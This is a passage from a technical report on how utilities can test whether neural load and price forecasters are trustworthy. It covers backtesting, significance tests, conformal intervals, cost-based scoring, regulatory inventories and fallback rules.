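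### Correcting a forecast without replacing the model

In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) measured how much they could improve the official day-ahead load forecasts published for seven European price zones without access to the models behind them. They argue that their method suits regulated settings, where any change to an approved model requires expensive revalidation.

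Their system combines three forecasts. The first is the official one. The second adds a fixed correction learned from past errors, and the third adds a correction that keeps changing as new outcomes arrive. After each outcome, the weight $w_i$ of each forecast changes according to its loss $\ell_i$:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{-\eta \ell_i}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-\eta \ell_j}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed. If all three start at one-third, $\eta$ is 1, and their losses are 1, 2 and 0.5, the new weights are 0.33, 0.12 and 0.55. A correction that stops helping soon loses its influence.

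The combination reduced the mean squared error in all seven zones, by between almost nothing and 57 percent (about 34 percent in RMSE). The reduction was generally larger where the official forecast was less accurate. The largest reduction suggests that at least one operator was publishing a forecast with large and fairly regular errors.

Single corrections were much riskier. Where the official forecast was already very accurate, a fixed correction fitted on earlier data raised the squared error by 102 percent, and a continually updated one raised it by 85 percent. The fixed correction made forecasts worse in three of the seven zones. It had not done so in any of the 28 tests that Kim and colleagues ran on general benchmarks, so a utility that tested it only on public benchmarks would have had no warning.

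The results also depended on which measure of "actual" load was used. Operators publish a provisional figure quickly and a settled one months later. When Kim and colleagues scored corrections trained on provisional figures against settled ones, forecasts improved in only four of the seven zones. For example, if the official forecast and the settled load are both 10,000 MW but the provisional figure is 9,800 MW, both corrections will lower the forecast towards 9,800 MW, and no weighted average of the official forecast and the two corrected ones can rise above 10,000 MW to compensate. Training on settled figures restored the improvement in all seven zones, even when those figures arrived 30 days late.

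These results weaken the case for replacing a model merely because its errors are large. A small correction might remove much of the error with far less effort, so a new network should be compared with the corrected forecast.

### Records that an auditor can follow

Poor accuracy is only one reason utilities hesitate to rely on AI. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, but that uneven or unauditable outputs limit its wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could trace which data an AI system had used, how it had acted and why.

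The problem is easiest to see in cybersecurity. Utility Dive gives the example of a tool that reduces 10,000 security alerts a day to 500. Most utilities would have no record to show an auditor who asked why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and whether that was acceptable under CIP-015-1, a North American standard for monitoring activity inside utilities' control networks.

A numerical forecaster should be easier to audit. It produces 24 or 96 numbers a day, which can be checked against the next day's load. If the utility has saved the inputs, the model's weights and any random seed, an engineer can run the forecast again and get essentially the same numbers. The record also has to include any changes people made. If a model forecast 5,000 MW and an operator raised it to 5,200 MW, the utility needs both figures to tell which was more accurate.

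Finding out why a forecast missed is harder, but still possible with a network. Suppose a winter forecast was 400 MW too low and the temperature forecast was 4 degrees too warm. With a regression that adds 60 MW per degree of cold, an engineer can work out by hand that the temperature error accounts for 240 MW of the miss. With a network, the engineer can rerun the saved model with the observed temperature and see how much the output changes. That check may be impossible for a pretrained model hosted by a provider, which may have retired the version that made the forecast.

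### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, opened an inquiry into their use of AI. Utility Dive reports that electric, gas and water utilities had 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI systems. They also had to disclose their policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted AI governance frameworks. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities will have to report twice a year.

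The commission's list of risks includes hallucinations, bias, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which is the closest to what forecasters mean by poor robustness. Hallucination is mainly a concern with language models, but people reading a load forecast face a similar problem when a network produces a plausible curve for a day unlike any in its training data.

The order covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition includes neural load forecasters and, read literally, temperature regressions running on a utility's computer. If utilities read it broadly, the inventories could show how many still forecast with classical models. Utilities that list only what they call AI could leave out a poorly tested regression while reporting a carefully tested network.

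An inventory is a modest first step, because a utility can describe a model fully without measuring its errors during a cold spell. Other states may follow. In October 2026, the office of Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review of utilities' use of AI (Roman, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act and reliability standards

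The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Their providers must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act sets no maximum forecast error.

A day-ahead load forecaster would probably not count as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect its physical integrity, or people and property, but that the infrastructure does not need to function. Its examples are water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres. A load forecast is closer to the opposite, because operators need it every day to schedule plants, and reserves and automatic controls protect against physical damage when it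 is wrong.

The legal classification could change with how the forecast is used, which matters much more than whether a transformer or an LSTM produced it. If a model predicts that a power line will overload and the grid's software then disconnects customers without human approval, the forecast is part of a protective system, and its failure could endanger people directly. A trader's price forecasting model would remain outside the category even if it used the same neural network.

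The duties for this category were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

In North America, NERC's reliability standards apply whatever forecasting model an operator uses. The standard for next-day planning, TOP-002, requires each balancing authority, the body that keeps supply and demand equal in its area, to have an operating plan that addresses expected demand. It doesn't prescribe a regression or a neural network, and an operator that changes models remains responsible for its plan.

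## Which tests would show that a network can be trusted?

A utility could reasonably trust a network that beats the best alternatives in a fair backtest, repeats the result after retraining, performs well on the worst days, lowers costs as well as errors, and then does the same on live data. The backtest should come first because it takes only days of computing and rules out most weak candidates, while a live trial can take a year. These tests can't prove that a network will stay accurate during an event unlike any in the record, so a utility also needs rules for returning to its old model.

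### A fair backtest

A backtest measures how well a model would have forecast past days using only the data available beforehand. The forecaster fits the model on data up to a certain day, forecasts the next day, then moves this starting point (the forecast origin) forward by a day and repeats. A year of this gives 365 forecasts. Hong and Lee tested their California models this way, starting with 180 days of history, refitting every 90 days and scoring 477 daily forecasts.

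Lago and colleagues recommend testing on at least a year of data, retraining as often as the model would be retrained in use, and choosing all settings before the test begins. They found studies that tried several network sizes on the test data and reported the best one. Other studies drew their test weeks at random from the whole record. If a Tuesday is in the test and the Monday and Wednesday are in the training data, the network can learn from the Wednesday, which a real forecaster would not yet have seen.

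A backtest must also use the data that was available at the time of each forecast. Kim and colleagues found that provisional and settled load figures differed by an average of 0.6 percent in Hungary and 9.4 percent in Italy. A backtest that supplies settled figures as "yesterday's load" lets the model use data that came out months later. The utility should therefore store every version of its data with its arrival time.

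Errors in archived forecasts can make a new model look better than it is. In the Dutch data, Kim and colleagues found 96 hours with official load forecasts above 500 gigawatts, when actual load was 13.5 gigawatts. Over four years, those hours would add about 1.3 gigawatts to the official forecast's mean absolute error, enough to make almost any other model look far better. Before looking at any model's results, the forecaster should write down the rules for excluding such data.

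### Weather the forecaster could not have known

Besides flattering models that depend on weather, observed weather in a backtest can change which model wins. Take the city where each degree of heat adds 40 MW. Model A follows temperature closely and has a typical error of 50 MW when it knows the temperature exactly. Model B uses only recent load and has a typical error of 85 MW. With observed temperatures, A wins easily. If real temperature forecasts are typically off by 2 degrees, they add an independent error of 80 MW to model A, for a total of

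$$\sqrt{50^2+80^2}\approx 94 \text{ MW},$$

and B is the better choice. Observed weather also hides part of the growth in error with the horizon, because weather forecasts get worse further ahead and observations don't.

Using weather forecasts instead of observations doesn't always reduce accuracy much, and *Weather Forecasting Error in Solar Energy Forecasting* (2017) reports only a small loss with archived forecasts. A utility can measure the loss on its own data by running the backtest once with archived forecasts and once with observations. The paper also reports tests that replace the forecast of one weather variable at a time with its true value, to show which weather forecast would be most worth improving.

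Some studies do not make a forecast at all. *Review of Low Voltage Load Forecasting* (2021) found that papers applying local demand forecasts to other tasks often leave it unclear whether they made a forecast or used the actual future values.

### Equal effort and strong opponents

Giving every model the same number of tuning trials can favor models with fewer settings. LEAR has one setting to choose and a network may have a dozen, so 20 trials could be plenty for LEAR and far too few for the network. A better rule is to tune each model until further trials no longer lower its validation error, and to report how many trials that took. Lago and colleagues describe a study that instead took networks tuned for one market and ran them in another without retuning them. All models should also receive the same information, though the layout can differ, since Xing and Kaheh's LSTM did badly when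 it received one row at a time.

A test should compare the network with the best classical model the utility could run, such as a well-maintained GAM for load or LEAR for prices, and with a tuned tree ensemble that uses the same weather inputs as the network. General benchmarks for foundation models don't include such an ensemble. Of the two best-known, GIFT-Eval has no tree-based models and fev-bench runs its baselines without covariates, according to Obermeier and colleagues.

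*A Comparative Study of Traditional Statistical Models and Deep Learning*, a student thesis on day-ahead load forecasts for Switzerland, shows why a test should include a tree ensemble. Without retraining, the RMSE was 370 megawatt-hours for a seasonal ARIMA with extra inputs (SARIMAX) and 320 for NBEATSx, a deep network. A comparison of these two alone would favour the network, but LightGBM, a tree ensemble, had an RMSE of 258, 19 percent lower than the network's.

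An average of several networks should be compared with an average of several classical models, because averaging alone reduces errors. All the models also have to forecast the same hours. Hong and Lee compare their best model's error of 3.68 percent with the 4.55 percent of the operator CAISO's own day-ahead forecasts, but their figure covers all 477 daily forecasts, while CAISO's covers a nine-day heat wave in July 2024. They present the comparison only as context, and it can't show that their model would have been more accurate than CAISO's during the heat wave.

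Careful design can't remove hindsight from a backtest, because the people who choose the inputs and training windows already know about the pandemic and the energy crisis. They may favour a model that happens to suit those events.

### Could the difference be luck?

Let $d_t$ be the old model's loss on day $t$ minus the network's, so that a positive value favours the network. The Diebold–Mariano test divides the average difference by its standard error:

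$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt N},\qquad \hat\sigma^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\hat\gamma_k .$$

Here $N$ is the number of days, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance of the differences, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ days apart. The weights $w_k$ shrink as $k$ grows, and $\hat\sigma$ is the long-run standard deviation. If the models were equally accurate, DM would fall outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

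For example, take 364 days, an average difference of 0.10 and a long-run standard deviation of 1.0:

$$\text{DM}=\frac{0.10}{1.0/\sqrt{364}}\approx 1.91 .$$

This is just short of the 1.96 threshold. Three more weeks with the same average and spread would push it over, so 1.96 shouldn't be treated as a sharp line between good and bad models. Lago and colleagues suggest testing each direction separately, which lowers the threshold to 1.645, and the same network passes that test. The utility has to choose which test to use before it sees the result.

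Autocorrelation matters because a model that does well today often does well tomorrow, so 364 days contain less information than 364 independent trials. If the correlation from one day to the next is 0.3 and fades steadily, a long-run standard deviation of 1.0 corresponds to an ordinary standard deviation of only 0.73. A forecaster who used the ordinary figure would get a statistic of 2.60 and report a clear win. This problem is likely in practice, since *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found strong autocorrelation in the errors of official German load forecasts.

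For day-ahead prices, Lago and colleagues recommend either one test on daily total errors or a separate test for each hour of the day. The hourly tests show at which hours a model is better, but if two models were equally accurate, 24 two-sided tests at the 5% level would produce about one "significant" result by chance. Tests for each of the 96 quarter-hours would produce about five.

### Repeating the test after retraining

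The Diebold–Mariano test compares two sets of forecasts and does not measure how much a network's forecasts vary between training runs. Suppose a team trains the same network five times, and its average gains over the old model are 0.14, 0.12, 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02. With 364 days and a long-run standard deviation of 1.0 in each run, the test statistics are 2.67, 2.29, 1.91, 0.95 and −0.38. If the team reported only the first run, it would claim a significant improvement, although only two of the five runs pass the test and one is worse than the old model.

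The repeats should cover every step the utility will repeat in use. If it plans to search for new settings each year, the test has to repeat the search as well, because Marcjasz and colleagues found differences of up to 10 percent between the results of separate searches. If it plans to average four networks, each repeat should average four newly trained ones. More training runs can't make up for a short test period, because if that period includes only one mild winter, every run is tested on the same winter.

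The Giacomini–White test asks a further question, whether information available yesterday predicts which model will do better today. It fits a regression

$$d_t=\phi_0+\phi_1 d_{t-1}+e_t$$

and tests whether both coefficients are zero. Suppose a network is better in calm weeks and LEAR is better in volatile ones, and the two cancel out over a year. The average difference is then close to zero and the Diebold–Mariano test finds nothing, but the Giacomini–White test may detect the pattern, and the utility could use it to shift weight between the models. The test assumes that the training window keeps a fixed length, so it suits a model trained on the latest four years better than one trained on all past data.

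Comparing many models also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 networks are all as good as the old model and their tests are independent, the chance that at least one looks significantly different at the 5 percent level is 64 percent. The model confidence set deals with this by testing all the candidates together. If the test rejects equal accuracy, the procedure drops the worst model and tests the rest again, until the test no longer rejects. The final set contains the best model with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. If the utility's GAM is still in the set, the backtest has not shown that any network is better.

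### The worst days

Before the test, a utility should choose specific stress periods, such as the first month of the 2020 lockdown and the coldest week of each winter. It should then report the error for each period separately, along with the error at the daily peak and on the ten worst days of the year.

These results come from very few events. A network with a one-in-four chance of failing badly in any cold spell would still have a 42 percent chance of getting through three without a bad failure. Simulated tests can add some evidence. An engineer can take the inputs from a real cold spell, lower the temperature by another five degrees, and check that the load forecast rises by a plausible amount. To test how the network handles faulty data, the eight simulated faults in SensorFault-Bench are a good place to start.

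A test of the tails also has to detect a model that avoids shortfalls by consistently forecasting too high. Hong and Lee report the reserve requirement alongside the average bias and the share of hours in which the forecast was too high. In one experiment they retrained PowerMamba, a state space model, with a penalty meant to limit over-forecasting. Its reserve requirement fell to 7.4 percent of the forecast, the lowest in the experiment. But the forecast was too high in 94 percent of hours, by an average of 2,027 MW, and the mean absolute percentage error more than doubled to 9.0 percent. The same penalty worked much better on iTransformer, where it cut the bias from 1,862 to 456 MW and raised the reserve requirement only from 13.8 to 15.2 percent.

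### Interval coverage and conformal prediction

A model's intervals can have good average coverage and still miss far too often for long stretches. A test should therefore measure coverage for each hour of the day, as in Marcjasz and colleagues' study, and for each stress period.

*Conformal prediction* builds intervals from a model's past errors and works with any forecaster, whether a GAM or a transformer. Take 99 days that the model was not trained on, list the absolute error for 6 p.m. on each, and sort them from smallest to largest. The 90th value, $q$, becomes the half-width of the interval:

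$$[\hat y-q,\ \hat y+q].$$

If the next day's error is drawn in the same way as the other 99, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the first 90, whatever the model and whatever the distribution of its errors.

The guarantee requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the days would not change the errors' joint distribution. Energy data violate this condition even in quiet times, because errors are autocorrelated and vary with the season. A sudden shift makes the violation much worse. Suppose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100 MW, so $q$ is about 164 MW. If a shift doubles the standard deviation to 200 MW, the same interval contains the outcome only 59 percent of the time.

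An adaptive version widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit:

$$q\leftarrow q+\gamma\,(m-0.1),$$

where $m$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With $\gamma=20$ MW, a miss adds 18 MW and a hit removes 2 MW, so the width stays level when one day in ten is a miss. This keeps long-run coverage close to 90 percent even under shift, but it promises nothing about any particular month. After the break in the example, misses rise to 41 percent, and the half-width at first grows by only about 6 MW a day. It has to grow by 165 MW to restore the coverage.

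Kim and colleagues used this method on load forecasts for seven European zones. In five of them, coverage was within 4 percentage points of the intended 90 percent, but in Portugal it was only 79 percent. Fixed-width intervals based on earlier errors did worse there, covering 68 percent. Coverage alone isn't enough to choose a method, because intervals that are very wide on most days and very narrow on the rest can also give 90 percent coverage on average. The test should therefore include a score that penalises both width and misses.

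### Turning errors into money

A cost test applies the same decision rules to each model's forecasts and compares the resulting costs. A grid operator's costs include reserves and emergency power. A supplier's costs are mainly charges for imbalances, the differences between the power it scheduled and the power its customers used.

Switzerland penalises imbalances in both directions. A supplier that scheduled too little power pays, in euros per megawatt-hour,

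$$1.1\times\bigl(\max(\text{spot price},\ \text{balancing prices})+5\bigr),$$

and a supplier that scheduled too much receives

$$0.9\times\bigl(\min(\text{spot price},\ \text{balancing prices})-5\bigr).$$

If the spot price is 100 euros and the grid operator needs no balancing power, a shortage costs 15.50 euros per megawatt-hour more than buying at the spot price, and a surplus earns 14.50 euros less. If the operator has to buy balancing power at 300 euros, the extra cost of a shortage rises to 235.50 euros. The cost of the same error therefore also depends on the state of the rest of the grid at the time.

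*A Comparative Study of Traditional Statistical Models and Deep Learning* used these charges to score its Swiss load forecasts. The table shows the costs, excluding holidays, for four of the models, none of which was retrained during the test.

| Model | RMSE (MWh) | MAE (MWh) | Balancing cost compared with SARIMAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 258 | 183 | +0.8% |
| Feed-forward network | 289 | 191 | −8.7% |
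| NBEATSx | 320 | 220 | +4.6% |
| SARIMAX | 370 | 237 | – |

SARIMAX had the largest errors of the four but the second-lowest cost. NBEATSx had smaller errors but cost more, because its forecasts tended to miss in the more expensive direction during working hours and evenings. Leaving out holidays probably doesn't explain the reversal, since the deep models struggled with holidays. The average of all the models' forecasts had the lowest cost and the smallest errors in the thesis.

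A few extreme prices can determine the result of a test like this. The highest shortage price in the Swiss data was 14,865 euros per megawatt-hour, about 63 times the average, so the utility should calculate the total cost both with and without the most expensive hours. One student thesis on one country can't show how often such reversals happen.

The cost of a forecast error also depends on the hour. In *Cost-Oriented Load Forecasting* (2021), errors cost little between 7 a.m. and noon and much more between 3 and 7 p.m. Training models to minimise that cost made them forecast too high. Larger errors still generally went with higher costs in that study, so average error is often a useful first filter, but it shouldn't decide the final choice.

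For price forecasts, the link between error and profit can be weak. Maciejowska and colleagues describe simulations in which poor price forecasts easily cut a gas plant's profit to 20 percent below the maximum, while a coal plant rarely lost more than 10 percent. Forecasts that were too low did much more harm than those that were too high. They also cite an estimate that a 1 percent improvement in percentage error lowers buyers' electricity costs by about 0.1 to 0.35 percent. *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) found no apparent correlation between lower error and higher profit per trade in data from the European exchange EPEX.

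Profit can also be a misleading test, because a trader can earn more by taking risks that the forecasts understate. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) compared models by simulating trades with a battery. Models based on LEAR earned the highest profits, but their estimates of value at risk (a loss that should be exceeded only on a fixed share of days) were badly calibrated. A trader who set a risk limit by those estimates would have exceeded it more or less often than intended.

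### Forecasts registered before the outcome

The surest way to keep future data out of a test is to collect the forecasts before the outcomes occur. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a public platform that does this for energy data. At a fixed time each day, it gives participants the latest 1,000 values of each series. They then have until the next value arrives, usually 15 minutes or an hour, to submit a forecast for the next one or three days. The platform rejects late entries and scores the others once the outcomes are known. This ensures that even a pretrained model was not trained on the outcomes it is tested on. The platform also stores each version of its data, so researchers can later reconstruct which data were available when a forecast was made.

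The platform takes entries for German and neighbouring prices from 2 and 3 p.m. UTC, after the day-ahead auction has fixed the next day's prices. These price-forecasting rounds are free of leakage only if they cover days the auction has not yet priced.

The platform started with 186 series of load, generation and prices. To fill its ranking, the team replayed 2025 in more than 5,000 rounds and included each model only in rounds from its release date onward. The table shows three of the models. The scaled error is the absolute error divided by that of a naive forecast. The Elo rating, borrowed from chess, depends on how often a model beats the others in the same round.

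| Model | Rounds | Elo rating | Scaled error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1,289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1,270 | 0.682 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

On the standard Elo scale used in chess, Chronos-2's 367-point lead over the seasonal naive forecast means it should win about 89 percent of rounds between them. Its 19-point lead over TiRex is well within the margin of error and implies winning only 53 percent. TiRex has the lower average scaled error, but the two models' averages cover different seasons because Chronos-2 entered in mid-October and TiRex at the end of May.

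These results don't show whether a foundation model should replace a classical one. The only baselines are naive forecasts and simple averages, and Obermeier and colleagues point out that the platform has no tree ensembles and supplies no weather forecasts. The platform also scores only single-number forecasts. But a utility could easily copy the procedure by saving each day's forecasts from its GAM and its network, with a timestamp, in a file that nobody can edit afterwards.

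### Running the network beside the old model

In a parallel run, the network produces a forecast every day under real conditions while operators keep using the old model's forecast. This can reveal problems that a backtest misses, such as a weather file that arrives ten minutes after the deadline or a clock change that shifts the inputs by an hour.

A short parallel run provides little evidence about accuracy. The network in the significance example has a true average gain of 0.10 a day, with a long-run standard deviation of 1.0. Its chance of looking worse than the old model is about 35 percent after two weeks, 17 percent after 90 days and 3 percent after a year. The trial should therefore include both a summer and a winter peak, and the utility should fix its length in advance so that nobody ends it during a lucky month.

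Once the network replaces the old model, the utility needs rules for switching back. If an essential input is missing, the system can switch immediately. If the two models' forecasts differ by more than they did on 99 percent of days in the backtest, a person should review them before operators act. In ordinary conditions, this would cause three or four alerts a year. An alert can't show which model is wrong, and in an unusual cold spell the network may be right.

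With the same figures as before, a rule that switches to the old model whenever the network did worse over the past two weeks would often replace the network even though it is the better forecaster. Switching back and forth would also make the forecasts less stable from one update to the next. A longer window and a stricter condition for switching back reduce both problems but delay the response to a real failure.

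The utility can replay these rules in the backtest, with the delays in its real data, and compare the total cost with that of using either model alone. It should also rehearse a failure by cutting off an input. The fallback works only if somebody keeps the old model up to date, because a GAM that nobody has refitted for three years could fail in the same crisis as the network.

### What downside-controlled combination guarantees

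Kim and colleagues offer an alternative to switching. Their weighted combination of an operator's forecast and two corrected versions aims at "downside control", meaning that the result should never be much worse than the operator's own forecast. The theory behind it compares the combination's total loss over $T$ forecasts, $L_{\text{comb}}$, with the total loss of the best single forecast in it, $L_{\text{best}}$:

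$$L_{\text{comb}}\le L_{\text{best}}+c\sqrt{T\ln K}.$$

$K$ is the number of forecasts in the combination, and $c$ depends on how large a single loss can be. Because the operator's forecast is one of the $K$, the combination's total loss can exceed the operator's by at most the last term. Dividing that term by $T$ bounds the average excess. With three forecasts and $c=1$, the average excess is at most 0.105 times the operator's usual squared error after 100 days and 0.055 times after a year.

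This guarantee covers only the long-run total, so it gives no protection on a particular day. If the operator's forecast is exactly right and a correction with a weight of 0.3 is 1,000 MW too low, the combined forecast is 300 MW too low. The only firm limit for a single hour is that a weighted average can't be worse than the worst forecast in it. Nobody knows the largest possible loss in advance, so $c$ is unknown too. Kim and colleagues also used a fixed learning rate instead of the one the theory requires, and they say their worst-case results were measured and do not follow from the bound.

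Across seven load zones and five runs in each, the largest measured increase in squared error over the operator's forecast was 0.37 percent. But this protection depends on conditions that Kim and colleagues discovered through failures. The forecasts in the combination must change slowly compared with the time it takes for outcomes to arrive, or the weights will reflect an earlier version of a forecast. The system must also learn from the same version of the load data that is used to evaluate it.

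The combination also needs enough history to set its starting weights. On exchange-rate data, it improved the original forecast when there were 303 past starting points for fitting the correction. In a test with a longer horizon and only 120 starting points, it made the forecast 23 percent worse.

Adding a promising forecast can also weaken the protection. When the team added a fourth forecast, which corrected for the average of recent errors, the average improvement across the zones rose from 13.7 to 20.9 percent. But in Denmark, where the official forecast was already very accurate, the squared error rose by 5 percent. The new forecast started with 60 percent of the weight because it had done well in the period used to set the starting weights, and most of the increase in error came before the first outcomes arrived.

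A utility could use the same method to introduce a network gradually, treating the old model's forecast as the one to protect. Running both models in parallel beforehand could supply the history needed to set the starting weights. Kim and colleagues didn't test this use of the method, and a network that changes a lot with each retraining might not meet the first condition.

### Failures, tests and pass conditions

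The pass conditions below are this report's own proposal, and a utility should adjust them to its costs. The range allowed for interval coverage is about how much coverage would vary by chance when measured for one hour of the day over a year.

| Possible failure | Test | Sample pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| The network beat only weak or badly tuned rivals | One-year rolling backtest with archived weather forecasts, against a tuned classical model and a tuned tree ensemble | MAE at least 3% below the best rival's |
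| The lead is luck | Diebold–Mariano test that allows for autocorrelation | Statistic above 1.96 against the best rival |
| Retraining changes the result | Five repeats of the full search and training | Lower error than the old model in all five |
| Errors grow too fast with the horizon | Separate error for each horizon | No horizon more than 2% worse than the old model |
| Forecasts keep changing between updates | Record of every revision for each hour | Average revision no larger than the old model's |
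| The record is too short | Repeated training on shorter histories | Lower error than the old model with the history the site really has |
| Behaviour changes suddenly | Replay of a past break, with both models updated daily | Error in the first month no more than 5% above the old model's |
| Extreme weather causes large misses | Named storms and heat waves, plus the ten worst days | Reserve requirement no higher than the old model's, with average bias below 1% of load |
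| Inputs are missing or wrong | Simulated gaps, stuck meters and late weather forecasts | Error no higher than the old model's under the faults the utility sees most often |
| Intervals are too narrow | Coverage of 90% intervals by hour and by stress period | 87–93% for each hour of the day, and at least 80% in every stress period |
| Small errors fall at expensive times | Real reserve, imbalance or trading prices | Lower total cost, both with and without the ten most expensive hours |
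| The backtest contained leaked data | Forecasts registered before the outcome | At least half of the backtest lead remains |
| The system fails in daily use | Parallel run through a summer and a winter peak, with a rehearsed failure | No missed deadlines, and the fallback takes over before operators need the forecast |
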